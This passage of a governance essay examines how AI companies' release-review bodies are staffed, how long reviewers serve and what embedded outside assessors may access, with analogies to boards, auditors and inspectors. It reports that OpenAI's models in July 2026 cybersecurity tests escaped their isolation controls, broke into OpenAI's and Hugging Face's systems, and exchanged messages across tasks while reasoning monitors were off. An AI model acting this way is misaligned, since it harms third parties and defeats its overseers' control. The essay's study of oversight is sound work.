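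The other complaint is about timing. In April 2025 OpenAI had no safeguard standard for a model at the Critical level, and wrote that it expected to add to the framework before any model got there. Astra reached that level in September 2026, and the framework had not been revised. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards when it should have had a standard ready. OpenAI did pause some of the work, and it set out the safeguards it required before it released the model. But the people assessing Astra had no agreed standard, so they had to rely more on their own judgement.

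OpenAI has said it will fix this. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of its rules. On 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework to Astra. It does not appear to have changed the advisory group's terms since then, but a new version of the rules could change them.

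### A committee that can halt a release

One board runs OpenAI, and another runs the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release. It got this power from agreements OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025, when the company restructured. Under the same agreements, the company's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.

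Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had formally asked for a delay twice. He said its requests for more information had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had pushed back.

Two delays could mean that the committee is vigilant, or that it accepts nearly everything it reviews. Kolter's testimony, as Not For Private Gain reports it, does not settle this, because it omits which models were involved, what worried the committee and what changed during the delay. The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. Research ethics boards also seldom refuse a study, and they influence research mostly through the changes they request.

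The committee's members serve part-time, and the campaigners found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. If it has none, the committee depends on the organization it oversees for its information, as NASA's safety staff did. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which decisions the committee is entitled to stop.

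The two boards have mostly the same members. For some time, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The restructuring agreements required a second such director within a year, and the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, two of the 11 Foundation directors now sit only on the Foundation's board. The other nine also sit on the company's board, so they have to oversee a company they help to run.

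Christiano is a well-known safety researcher whose career shows how small the field is. He worked at OpenAI until 2021, then founded the research group whose evaluation team became METR, and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's oversight trust. He has no seat on the company's board, but he did some of his formative work there, which makes him partly an insider. He may recognise dangers that a director from banking would miss, but he is less likely to notice an assumption that the whole field shares.

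Two other recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, come from outside AI and sit on both boards. Each runs a business that is a prominent OpenAI customer, which is a possible conflict of interest.

### What staff decided before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's most serious known safety failure involved models it had not yet released. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges this and adds that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain reconstructed what staff did before the break-ins, largely from OpenAI's own disclosures.

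| Date (2026) | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents on separate tasks were exchanging messages | A team noticed but did not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity came from a particular evaluation | Responders advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents had crashed an internal server | The company patched it |
| 7 July | The same problems had occurred | The company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
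| Mid-July | Hugging Face had publicly reported an attack | OpenAI realised, about a week after the attack, that its models were responsible |

On 27 June the responders treated continuing the test as the default. If the rule had been to stop a test until someone explained the strange behaviour, the same evidence would probably have stopped this one. One employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that staff had grown used to them, as NASA's managers had grown used to damaged seals.

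A single remark is weak evidence of that, though, and there is another explanation. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations, so the responders, whether new or experienced, may have had too little information to see how serious the problem was. OpenAI hasn't published how long any of them had worked there, so we can't tell from the incident whether veterans or newcomers made the mistakes. Inexperience is at least as plausible a cause as too much experience, because the company's head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the attack and the campaigners report heavy turnover among its safety staff.

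None of these was a release decision, and it is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier warnings. A board that meets shortly before a product launch would have met too late.

OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a large reinforcement learning run, a late stage of training, before continuing it. The company said it had not yet reached its aim of full safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had cut frontier training off from the live internet and could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also reviews a model before staff can use it and again before release. Stopping a job still depends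 on someone giving the order, and in June the responders could have recommended a stop but thought it unnecessary.

Employees can also object, and OpenAI's framework lets any of its staff report a suspected breach. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that recent firings at OpenAI show the danger of relying on self-regulation. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not a neutral source. But if staff believe that objecting could get them fired, fewer warnings will reach the people who decide.

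### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic makes release decisions under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger protections for more capable models. Under the May 2025 version, staff report on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether to go ahead. If they decide to proceed, they must tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting on the decision. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to rely more on public reports about risk and less on a promise to pause unilaterally, so these roles may have changed.

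Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power than OpenAI's advisers, because the job includes approving releases. In October 2024 the post passed from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan, who was also the company's chief science officer. A co-founder can refuse the chief executive more easily than a junior employee could, but he also has a longer attachment to the company's earlier judgements and probably a large stake in it.

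Anthropic designed the trust to balance this. The trustees, who hold no financial interest in the company, would in time choose a majority of its directors. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so management doesn't control who stays. However, to stop a release against management's wishes, the trustees would have to act through the directors they had chosen, and the release could happen first.

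Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve the plan for dealing with a model that comes close to a dangerous level of ability. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has led the AGI Safety Council. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, gives the decision to a leadership team, which can approve a release, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. Neither document lists the members or specifies how long they serve. At both companies, the reviewers answer to the same management as the people who built the model.

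### Assessors inside the companies

Since October 2026, two companies have let outsiders work inside them as embedded assessors. The assessors examine models and safety practices with more access than outside testers usually get, and they publish what they find, but they don't decide on releases. Both companies had signed an accord with the White House that commits them to working with independent evaluators.

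Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, which sent six people. They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

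OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms are tighter.

| Assessor | Host | Length of stay | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Ongoing | Redactions in fixed categories |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Four months | Redactions; conditions on using what staff say |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | Redactions; nothing about models used only internally |

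According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller project on whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, which matters because the factory auditors in an earlier section recorded fewer violations when the factory paid them. But OpenAI approves which Transluce staff can take part and decides each request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what it got.

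METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work. Few assessors could expect a multibillion-dollar offer from the company they assess, but Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down.

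The most useful part of the OpenAI scheme may be Transluce's private reporting to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee receives Transluce's full findings, without redactions, and Transluce can also bring it disputes about access. The committee can stop a release but has few sources of information of its own. If it reads these reports and acts on them, it will depend less on what management tells it.

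Critics say OpenAI promised more access than it has given. In September Altman had pledged employee-like access, and Transluce itself says its access falls short of that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In June, when staff were discussing whether to stop an evaluation, the internal messages might have revealed more than any test score.

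OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. OpenAI has some reason to be careful, because a leak of its models' weaknesses could help attackers, but Anthropic gave METR wider access despite facing the same danger.

OpenAI can also affect when the findings appear. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because publishing them early would help attackers. It is less clearly justified for a finding about the company's judgement, because outsiders cannot exploit it.

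The assessors' independence is also in dispute. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR still fails as a check, because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants and because METR's people are too close to Anthropic's. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports, which answers part of the complaint but does not change the social ties.

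Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports criticism of some evaluators for their links to effective altruism. These critics expect the evaluators to exaggerate the danger, while others expect them to go easy on the company. Both groups could be right about different people, and a company could test either claim by having evaluators with different backgrounds judge the same evidence separately.

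OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are required gaps between working for an organisation and judging it, in either order. These measures matter a lot in this field because assessors and developers hire from the same small group of researchers, and an assessor who hopes to join a company has a reason to soften criticism of it.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners can rely on a regulator with legal powers, but METR can only publish. Still, according to NPR, a METR report in November about how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research led to calls for new regulation.

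Six weeks is barely enough for assessors to learn how a company works, but those who stay for several years may come to see the company as its own staff do. By medical device inspectors' second or third visit to a plant, their findings were a less reliable guide to its later recalls. Apollo is not starting fresh, because it had already worked with OpenAI on several studies.

### Why "long-serving" may mean three years

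Companies publish very little about how long their reviewers have served. OpenAI's framework doesn't list the members of its advisory group or when they joined. But these review bodies are so new that nobody can have served on them for long.

| Body or post | Set up | Longest possible service by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Long-Term Benefit Trust | September 2023 | About 3 years |
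| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | December 2023 | 3 years |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | May 2024 | About 2½ years |
| METR's team at Anthropic | October 2026 | 2 months |

All these people would be fairly new by the standards of a research ethics committee in England, where members can usually stay for ten years. They would fall into the second-newest group at most in the patent study that tracked examiners by length of service. Evidence about what happens after eight or ten years on a review body therefore doesn't apply to any of them yet.

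Three years can still be a long time to serve as a reviewer when the models change this fast. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical only 17 months after it wrote that its models' limitations had kept them safe. Anyone who joined the advisory group at the start and stayed has spent about half their service reviewing those weaker models, and may have kept some habits from that period, as patent examiners did from theirs.

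People can serve much longer at a company than on its review body, and those who have been there longest tend to make the final decision. Altman has led OpenAI since 2019, apart from a few days in 2023, and Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since he co-founded it in 2021. Legg has been at DeepMind for 16 years. OpenAI's advisers serve yearly terms, but the chief executive who accepts or rejects their advice has no set term, so a rule that rotated only the advisers would leave the longest-serving reviewer in place.

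### Shares that grow with service

AI companies usually pay employees partly in shares, or in rights to shares, which they earn over several years. A long-serving reviewer therefore tends to have more money at stake in a release than a new reviewer, and the gap can be very large if the company has grown quickly.

Suppose a company gives every employee $100,000 of shares each year and the share price doubles each year, from $1 in 2022 to $16 in 2026. Someone who has received all five grants and sold nothing owns 193,750 shares worth $3.1 million. A colleague who has just received a first grant owns 6,250 shares worth $100,000. The veteran has received five times as many grants, but their shares are worth 31 times as much. If delaying a model would cut the share price by 5%, the delay would cost the veteran $155,000 and the newcomer $5,000.

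The effect on judgement may be smaller than one would expect from those figures. Many veterans have sold some of their shares, and a rich person may care less about another $155,000 than a new graduate cares about $5,000. Shareholders also lose money if a model causes a disaster. But their shares can only fall to zero, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit. A reviewer who thought only about the share price would therefore still take more risk than the public would want.

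This makes length of service hard to study at an AI company. If veterans approved more models than newcomers, the cause might be habit, skill or the value of their shares. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know the reviewers' shareholdings, which companies don't publish. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. It would then have to disclose what its directors and top executives own, but probably not the holdings of most people on the advisory group.

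A body with no company employees as members can also have a financial stake in the company. The committee that can halt OpenAI's releases belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, and Not For Private Gain puts the Foundation's holding in OpenAI at close to $200 billion. That money is for charity, not for the directors, but a 5% fall in the share price would leave the Foundation with about $10 billion less to give away.

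## Length of service: term limits, rotation and replacing a whole board

No published evidence supports either OpenAI's renewable one-year terms or the usual ten-year limit for members of English research ethics committees. But researchers have looked for an ideal length of service on company boards, where they can compare thousands of cases.

### Company boards: a peak at about ten years

Huang and Hilary (2018), in *Zombie board*, studied 2,222 listed US companies from 1998 to 2010. For each company and year, they averaged the service of the outside directors, who are not company executives. The typical board averaged about eight years. They compared this figure with Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets, using an equation of this form:

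Q = *a* + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*T*² + other factors

*T* is the board's average tenure in the previous year. If *b*₁ is positive and *b*₂ is negative, Q rises with tenure at first and then falls, peaking at *T* = −*b*₁/(2*b*₂). Huang and Hilary found the peak at about 10 years, although the curve was fairly flat between 8 and 11 years.

The effect is small. An increase in average tenure from five years to seven was associated with a rise in Q from about 1.70 to 1.72. On the same curve, Q would be about 4% lower at an average tenure of three years than at ten.

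Huang and Hilary's explanation is that directors learn the business over time but also grow closer to its managers and challenge them less. In support, they also found that long service did more damage where the chief executive was powerful, for example as a founder or board chair, and that short service did more damage at companies whose profits outside analysts found hard to predict. An AI company run by its founder may have both features, so the best length of service for its directors could be longer or shorter than ten years.

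Poor performance could also lead to long service, since a failing company may struggle to recruit new directors and its existing ones stay. To check this, Huang and Hilary looked at 151 sudden deaths of outside directors. Suppose seven directors average 12 years and one who has served 24 years dies. The other six average ten, so the death moves the board to the peak. If the seven had averaged eight years and the one who died had served 20, the average would have dropped to six, further from the peak.

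Share prices rose by about 1% over three days when a director's death moved the board's average length of service towards ten years, and fell by about 1.4% when it moved the average away. Poor performance can't easily explain that pattern. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may have been reacting to the loss of a particular person.

For a release board, the larger problem is that Q measures value to shareholders, which directors could raise by approving a profitable but dangerous product. The study's results on financial reporting are more relevant, because checking accounts is a form of review. Reporting quality also rose and then fell as tenure increased.

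The ten-year peak is for the board's average tenure, not a limit for each member. Britain's corporate governance code asks companies to explain why a director who has served more than nine years still counts as independent. If every director left at nine years and arrivals were evenly spread, the board's average tenure would be 4.5 years, well below the peak. Mixing veterans and newcomers may also help. Among boards with long average tenure, the loss of value was smaller where directors' lengths of service varied more, though the difference in profitability was not statistically significant.

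### Audit partners: what a handover costs

US rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over after five years, although the audit firm can stay. The aim is to stop the partner from growing too close to the client and to have someone look at the accounts afresh.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz tested this rule in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, using confidential data from the US audit regulator. The data covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory rotations between 2008 and 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, the researchers found no evidence that audit quality declined the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it.

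After a compulsory change of partner, audits took more hours and earned lower fees, but both effects reversed as the new partner stayed on. Auditors presumably spent some of the extra hours learning about the client. Firms also had successors shadow the outgoing partner before the change. Audit quality may have held up in the first year only because firms spent time and money protecting it, so a release board that changed members without a handover might do worse.

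Unplanned changes and larger changes seem to be riskier. An earlier version of the study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), found that early partner rotations and changes of audit firm were more disruptive than compulsory rotations and more likely to affect quality. Changing several members of the audit team together also appeared more disruptive than changing the lead partner alone.

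Because of the five-year rule, few partners stayed long enough for the study to show what happens after eight or ten years. Studies of how long a whole audit firm keeps a client cover longer periods. Huang and Hilary cite three in which quality rose at first and later fell, but older studies found either a steady rise or a steady fall.

### Inspectors stationed at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. Like METR's staff at Anthropic, these resident inspectors work every day beside the people they assess. Congress worried early on that the inspectors would lose their objectivity, and the NRC responded partly by limiting how long each could stay at one plant.

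The NRC has repeatedly changed its length-of-service limit for resident inspectors. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, gives the early history. NRC (1998) and Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, record the two latest increases.

| Year | Longest stay at one plant | Main reason for the rule or change |
|---|---|---|
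| By 1980 | 3 years | Objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors; no known problem with objectivity |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Forced moves might drive out experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look and experienced staff for other offices |
| 1998 | 7 years | Budget |
| 2025 | 10 years | Trouble filling posts |

Each time the NRC relaxed the limit, staffing or money was at least part of the reason. None of these documents reports a test of whether inspectors found fewer problems the longer they stayed.

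The closest thing to an evaluation of the five-year rule is a 1983 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* opposed forced moves. Inspectors generally said they needed one to two years to get to know a plant, and some said that isolated faults they had noticed early on later formed patterns pointing to deeper problems.

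If learning a plant takes one to two years, an inspector on a three-year stay is fully effective for 33–67% of it. The share rises to 60–80% for a five-year stay, 71–86% for seven years and 80–90% for ten. The first extensions therefore raised the share much more than the latest one did, while any loss of objectivity could keep growing as stays lengthen.

GAO also feared that forced moves would make inspectors quit. When the NRC began reassigning regional inspectors to plants, annual attrition among reactor inspectors rose from 3.5% to 17%. Moving house also caused an estimated average loss of $7,700 per inspector. A release board could rotate its members without making anyone move, so it would avoid much of this attrition and expense.

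GAO had weaker evidence on objectivity. The NRC had not found a significant problem, but GAO accepted that the NRC's ways of testing for one were limited. Canada had kept resident inspectors for about 20 years without forcing them to move, and knew of no case in which one had lost objectivity. Neither record proves much, because an inspector who has slowly stopped noticing a fault is hard to identify.

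The limit may also have mattered less than it seemed. In November 1997, under the five-year rule, ordinary resident inspectors had spent an average of 1.4 years at their current plant, and senior ones 2.1 years. If everyone had stayed the full five years and arrivals had been evenly spread, the average would have been 2.5 years. Inspectors were leaving sooner because they were promoted or resigned, and 22% left the resident programme in the financial year to September 1997.

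The NRC has loosened its other restrictions. In 2024 it allowed managers to give an inspector more than one tour at the same plant, even without a break between them. NRC OIG (2025), a report from the agency's inspector general, described a complaint about an inspector who finished a tour at one plant, worked on matters involving its operator, and then took a post at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. The inspector general found no breach of policy but judged the agency's guidance on objectivity inconsistent.

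Commissioner Christopher Hanson wrote in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) that the NRC set the ten-year limit because having to move at least every seven years made the inspector job hard to fill. The Commission told staff to assess later how the change affected recruitment and retention. That assessment could show whether longer stays help the NRC keep inspectors, but not whether inspectors who stay longer miss more problems.

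The agency also has an easier way to refresh an inspector's judgement. Its June 2026 manual for nuclear fuel facilities, NRC (2026), requires resident inspectors to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site and normally allows about three months for a handover. The annual visit lets an inspector compare one site's standards with another's. At medical device plants, a similar break between an inspector's visits was associated with fewer recalls, although a colleague also inspected the plant during that break.

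Such visits are easy to cancel. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that the NRC received red, the worst rating, on its own measure of whether reactor inspectors were getting this varied experience. Aird attributes the result to the 2025 government shutdown and expects the rating to recover.

### Bank examiners

US bank regulators rotate examiners for similar reasons. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency says that rotating the examiners in charge of large banks promotes objectivity, cross-training and expertise. In its review of bank supervision, GAO adds that rotation guards against regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry instead of the public.

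That office and the Federal Reserve rotate people in key roles every five years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) rotates its examiners in charge but not the case managers who oversee large banks and can change examiners' findings. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* notes that a case manager could stay with one bank for years.

GAO recommended that the FDIC consider rotating its case managers. Examiners at two of the banks GAO selected had described biased behaviour by case managers, including informal meetings with the bank that may have been improper. The FDIC objected that some findings seemed to rest only on interviews. GAO did not compare the decisions of long-serving and newly assigned case managers, so its argument for rotation depends mainly on the danger of close relationships with banks.

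A new examiner who notices a problem still needs the power to act on it. The Federal Reserve rotated its examiners but was still slow to act on Silicon Valley Bank. Officials began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed in March 2023. GAO suggests that a lack of enforceable rules on how banks are run may have contributed to the delay.

Changing which agency examines a bank can make a large difference to the results. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) studied banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining, at intervals fixed by law. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The study tests the effect of the agency, not of individual examiners' length of service, and it doesn't establish how much of the difference came from greater accuracy and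 how much from a stricter cut-off. Still, replacing one state examiner with another might not have revealed most of that difference.

### Two committees replaced by the government

In July 2014 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) dismissed 11 founding members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on biological research that could be misused. The members had served for about nine years. NIH described the change as routine turnover that would bring in new expertise. Critics objected to losing people who remembered earlier disputes, especially one in 2012 over experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets.

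The board had not met since 2012, so the dismissals disrupted little work. In October 2014 the government paused funding for some experiments that could make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous, and asked the renewed board for advice. The board reported in 2016, and in 2017 the government ended the pause and introduced a new review process. Nobody can tell whether the dismissed members would have given better or earlier advice.

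The second, more drastic replacement came in June 2025, when the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the government on who should receive which vaccines. Kennedy said the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and that removing every member would restore public trust. Medical organisations objected, and the dismissed members warned in the medical journal *JAMA* that the vaccine programme had lost institutional knowledge.

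Kennedy's department said that 13 of the 17 members had joined in 2024. Most had therefore served for less than 18 months, so long service can't have been the main problem. The department also said that, without the removals, the new administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

Kennedy named eight replacements two days later, and seven of them took part in a meeting that month. They voted against using flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal. In December 2025 the committee, by then larger, voted to stop recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B dose at birth. Several states and medical societies began issuing their own vaccine advice. In March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts issued a preliminary ruling that the government had probably broken the law on advisory committees, and suspended the appointments of 13 new members and the committee's votes.

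These cases show that a committee can lose experience when its members are replaced abruptly. In the second case, the committee's advice also lost wide acceptance. The cases are weak evidence about tenure because the government chose both who left and who replaced them, so the members' opinions, expertise and relationship with the government could all change along with their length of service. Also, on the vaccine committee, newcomers mostly replaced other newcomers.

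### The arithmetic of staggered terms

Staggered terms replace members gradually. Suppose a board has nine seats with three-year terms, and three terms end each year. To start the pattern, three of the first members serve for one year, three for two years and three for three. Once the pattern is established, and if nobody serves a second term, the members' completed service looks like this:

| | First three members | Next three | Last three | Average |
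|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after a change | 0 years | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |
| Just before the next change | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 2 years |

If all nine members changed together every three years, their average length of service would swing between zero and three years. Over time, both boards average 1.5 years of service, but the staggered board always has six members with at least a year's experience. On the staggered board, an appointer who can't dismiss anyone also has to wait for a second round of appointments to fill a majority of the seats. The vaccine committee's overlapping terms didn't delay Kennedy in this way because he could remove members before their terms ended.

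If every member serves *L* years and equal numbers are replaced each year, average service is (*L* − 1)/2 years just after a change and (*L* + 1)/2 just before the next. A board would need 20-year terms to keep its average near ten years, where Huang and Hilary found the peak for company directors.

Reappointment can undo much of the staggering. If the nine members join in groups of three over successive years and each serves a second three-year term, nobody new joins for four years after the last group arrives. In that time, the board's average service climbs from one year to five.

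## Designs for a release board: seats, appointment and voting

Replacing a long-serving reviewer does little good if the successor has learned to overlook the same things. A company can try to choose members who miss different things and adopt voting rules that let one member's warning affect the decision.

### What one outsider adds

Suppose a release board has five members, all insiders, and each has a 30% chance of spotting any given hazard in a new model. If those chances are independent, all five miss a hazard with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the board catches about 83% of hazards.

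Now suppose that half of all hazards fall in a blind spot the insiders share, perhaps because they all learned to review on weaker models. They catch 83% of the other half but nothing in the blind spot, or 42% of all hazards. Adding insiders would hardly help, since ten would catch 49% and no number of them could catch more than half.

Replacing one insider with an outsider who lacks the blind spot but also spots 30% of hazards raises the share the board catches to 57%. The board still catches 83% of the hazards that insiders can see, and the outsider catches 30% of the rest. Even an outsider who spotted only 6% of hazards, both inside and outside the blind spot, would increase the share caught by as much as a fifth insider would.

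Majority voting can waste this advantage. Suppose it takes three votes to stop a release, and members vote only on what they noticed themselves. The board then stops 16% of the hazards that insiders can see and none of those in the blind spot, where the outsider is always outvoted four to one. Overall, it stops 8% of hazards, the same as a board of five insiders. The outsider's warning affects the decision only if the outsider persuades two colleagues or the rules give the warning some effect without a majority.

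Giving every member a veto would give it that force, but would also block more safe models. If each of the five members independently objects to 5% of safe models, the board would block 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of them.

### A veto or a further review

A board could instead let any member demand a further review without letting that member refuse the release outright. Suppose the further review confirms 80% of the real hazards that members raise and clears 90% of the safe models they wrongly question. For the board with one outsider, the three rules compare as follows:

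| Rule | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | Safe models delayed, then released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes out of five | 8% | 0.1% | None |
| Any member can veto | 57% | 23% | None |
| Any member can demand further review | 45% | 2% | 20% |

The table treats each dangerous model as having one hazard and leaves out cases where a false alarm happens to stop a dangerous model.

The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. If a false approval is seven times as bad as a false rejection, the veto is better than the further review only when more than about 20% of models are dangerous. If a false approval is 100 times as bad, the veto is better once about 2% are. Both figures ignore the downsides of delay, which would count against the review. A company could therefore let any member demand a further review of ordinary risks, and keep the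 one-person veto for harms on the scale of mass deaths.

The further review also has to go to people without the blind spot. If other insiders do it, they will dismiss every warning that only the outsider could have raised, and the share of dangerous models stopped falls from 45% to 33%, the same share that five insiders with the same right would stop.

### Four designs

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) weighs options for the membership, powers and voting rules of such a board, and considers overseeing releases as one of its possible jobs. It does not settle on a single design. The table combines some of those options with findings from other institutions. The numbers of seats and years are examples, since no published study appears to show that five seats work better than seven.

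| | Internal panel | Mixed panel | Committee of the company's board | Second panel for new kinds of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | Five employees from different teams | Three employees, two outsiders | Three directors from outside the company, with their own staff | Five outsiders from a vetted pool of 40 |
| Appointer | The board of directors | Directors choose the employees; a separate committee chooses the first outsiders | Whoever elects the directors | A public lottery |
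| Term | Three years, staggered, then a break | Three years, staggered | Up to nine years | One release |
| Blocking power | Any member can demand further review | Any member can demand further review | Can stop any release | Any two members can stop the release |
| Access to information | Full | Full, with the most sensitive files on site only | Full, through its staff | Full case file, in a secure room |
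| Likely failure | Shared blind spots; fear for careers | Outsiders defer to insiders | Reliance on what management reports | The company never calls a model new |
| Evidence | Weak | Moderate for mixed expertise, weak for the rest | Weak, mainly from accident inquiries | Very weak |

An internal panel is the quickest to set up, and its members know whom to ask when a test result looks odd. But Schuett and colleagues warn that management can disband such a panel, and that its members have less protection if they argue for something unpopular. Letting the directors appoint the members only reduces this danger, because managers still decide the members' pay and promotion. Some evidence for rotating members comes from medical device plants, where a visit by a different inspector was associated with fewer recalls, but rotation can't remove a blind spot that the whole staff shares.

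According to Schuett and colleagues, senior people tend to know more about the subject, and directors and managers may take them more seriously. They consider this especially important for a board that can only advise. But if any member can force a further review, members need less standing to have an effect, so the company is freer to choose them for their knowledge of a particular hazard.

The mixed panel is the board from the worked example with a second outsider added. If the two outsiders' chances of spotting a hazard are independent, 67% of hazards would be noticed by at least one member. Choosing the first outsiders is delicate. Google shut down an external advisory council one week after announcing it, after protests over some of its members. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee with enough time and expertise should often choose the first members, who would then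 choose their successors. They would allow removal only by a special majority and for a reason such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, never for how a member decided a case.

Outside board members who can't block a company's decisions have few options when it ignores them. Nine of the 11 members of Axon's ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. A contract can make an outside board's decisions binding, but a company that broke the contract would at worst face a claim for damages or a penalty.

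A committee of directors has authority inside the company, but most directors work part-time and depend on management for information. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes internal auditors as one remedy. These staff check whether a company's risk management and controls work, and they report to the board. Schuett lists three limits: auditing adds friction, senior management can capture the auditors, and the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a practice that doesn't work. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates the person who manages a risk from the directors who oversee management and from auditors who are shielded from peer pressure.

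Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, favour a team under a chief auditor employed by the company, who brings in outside specialists as needed. They also distinguish audits of a model from audits of how the company makes decisions. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it can delay a release, and its results go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditing the decision process costs less, and its results stay current for longer. The committee's staff could therefore audit the release board itself between releases, for instance by comparing what members wrote about a model with what the chief executive was told. All of these proposals are based on practice in other industries, and none reports a trial at an AI company.

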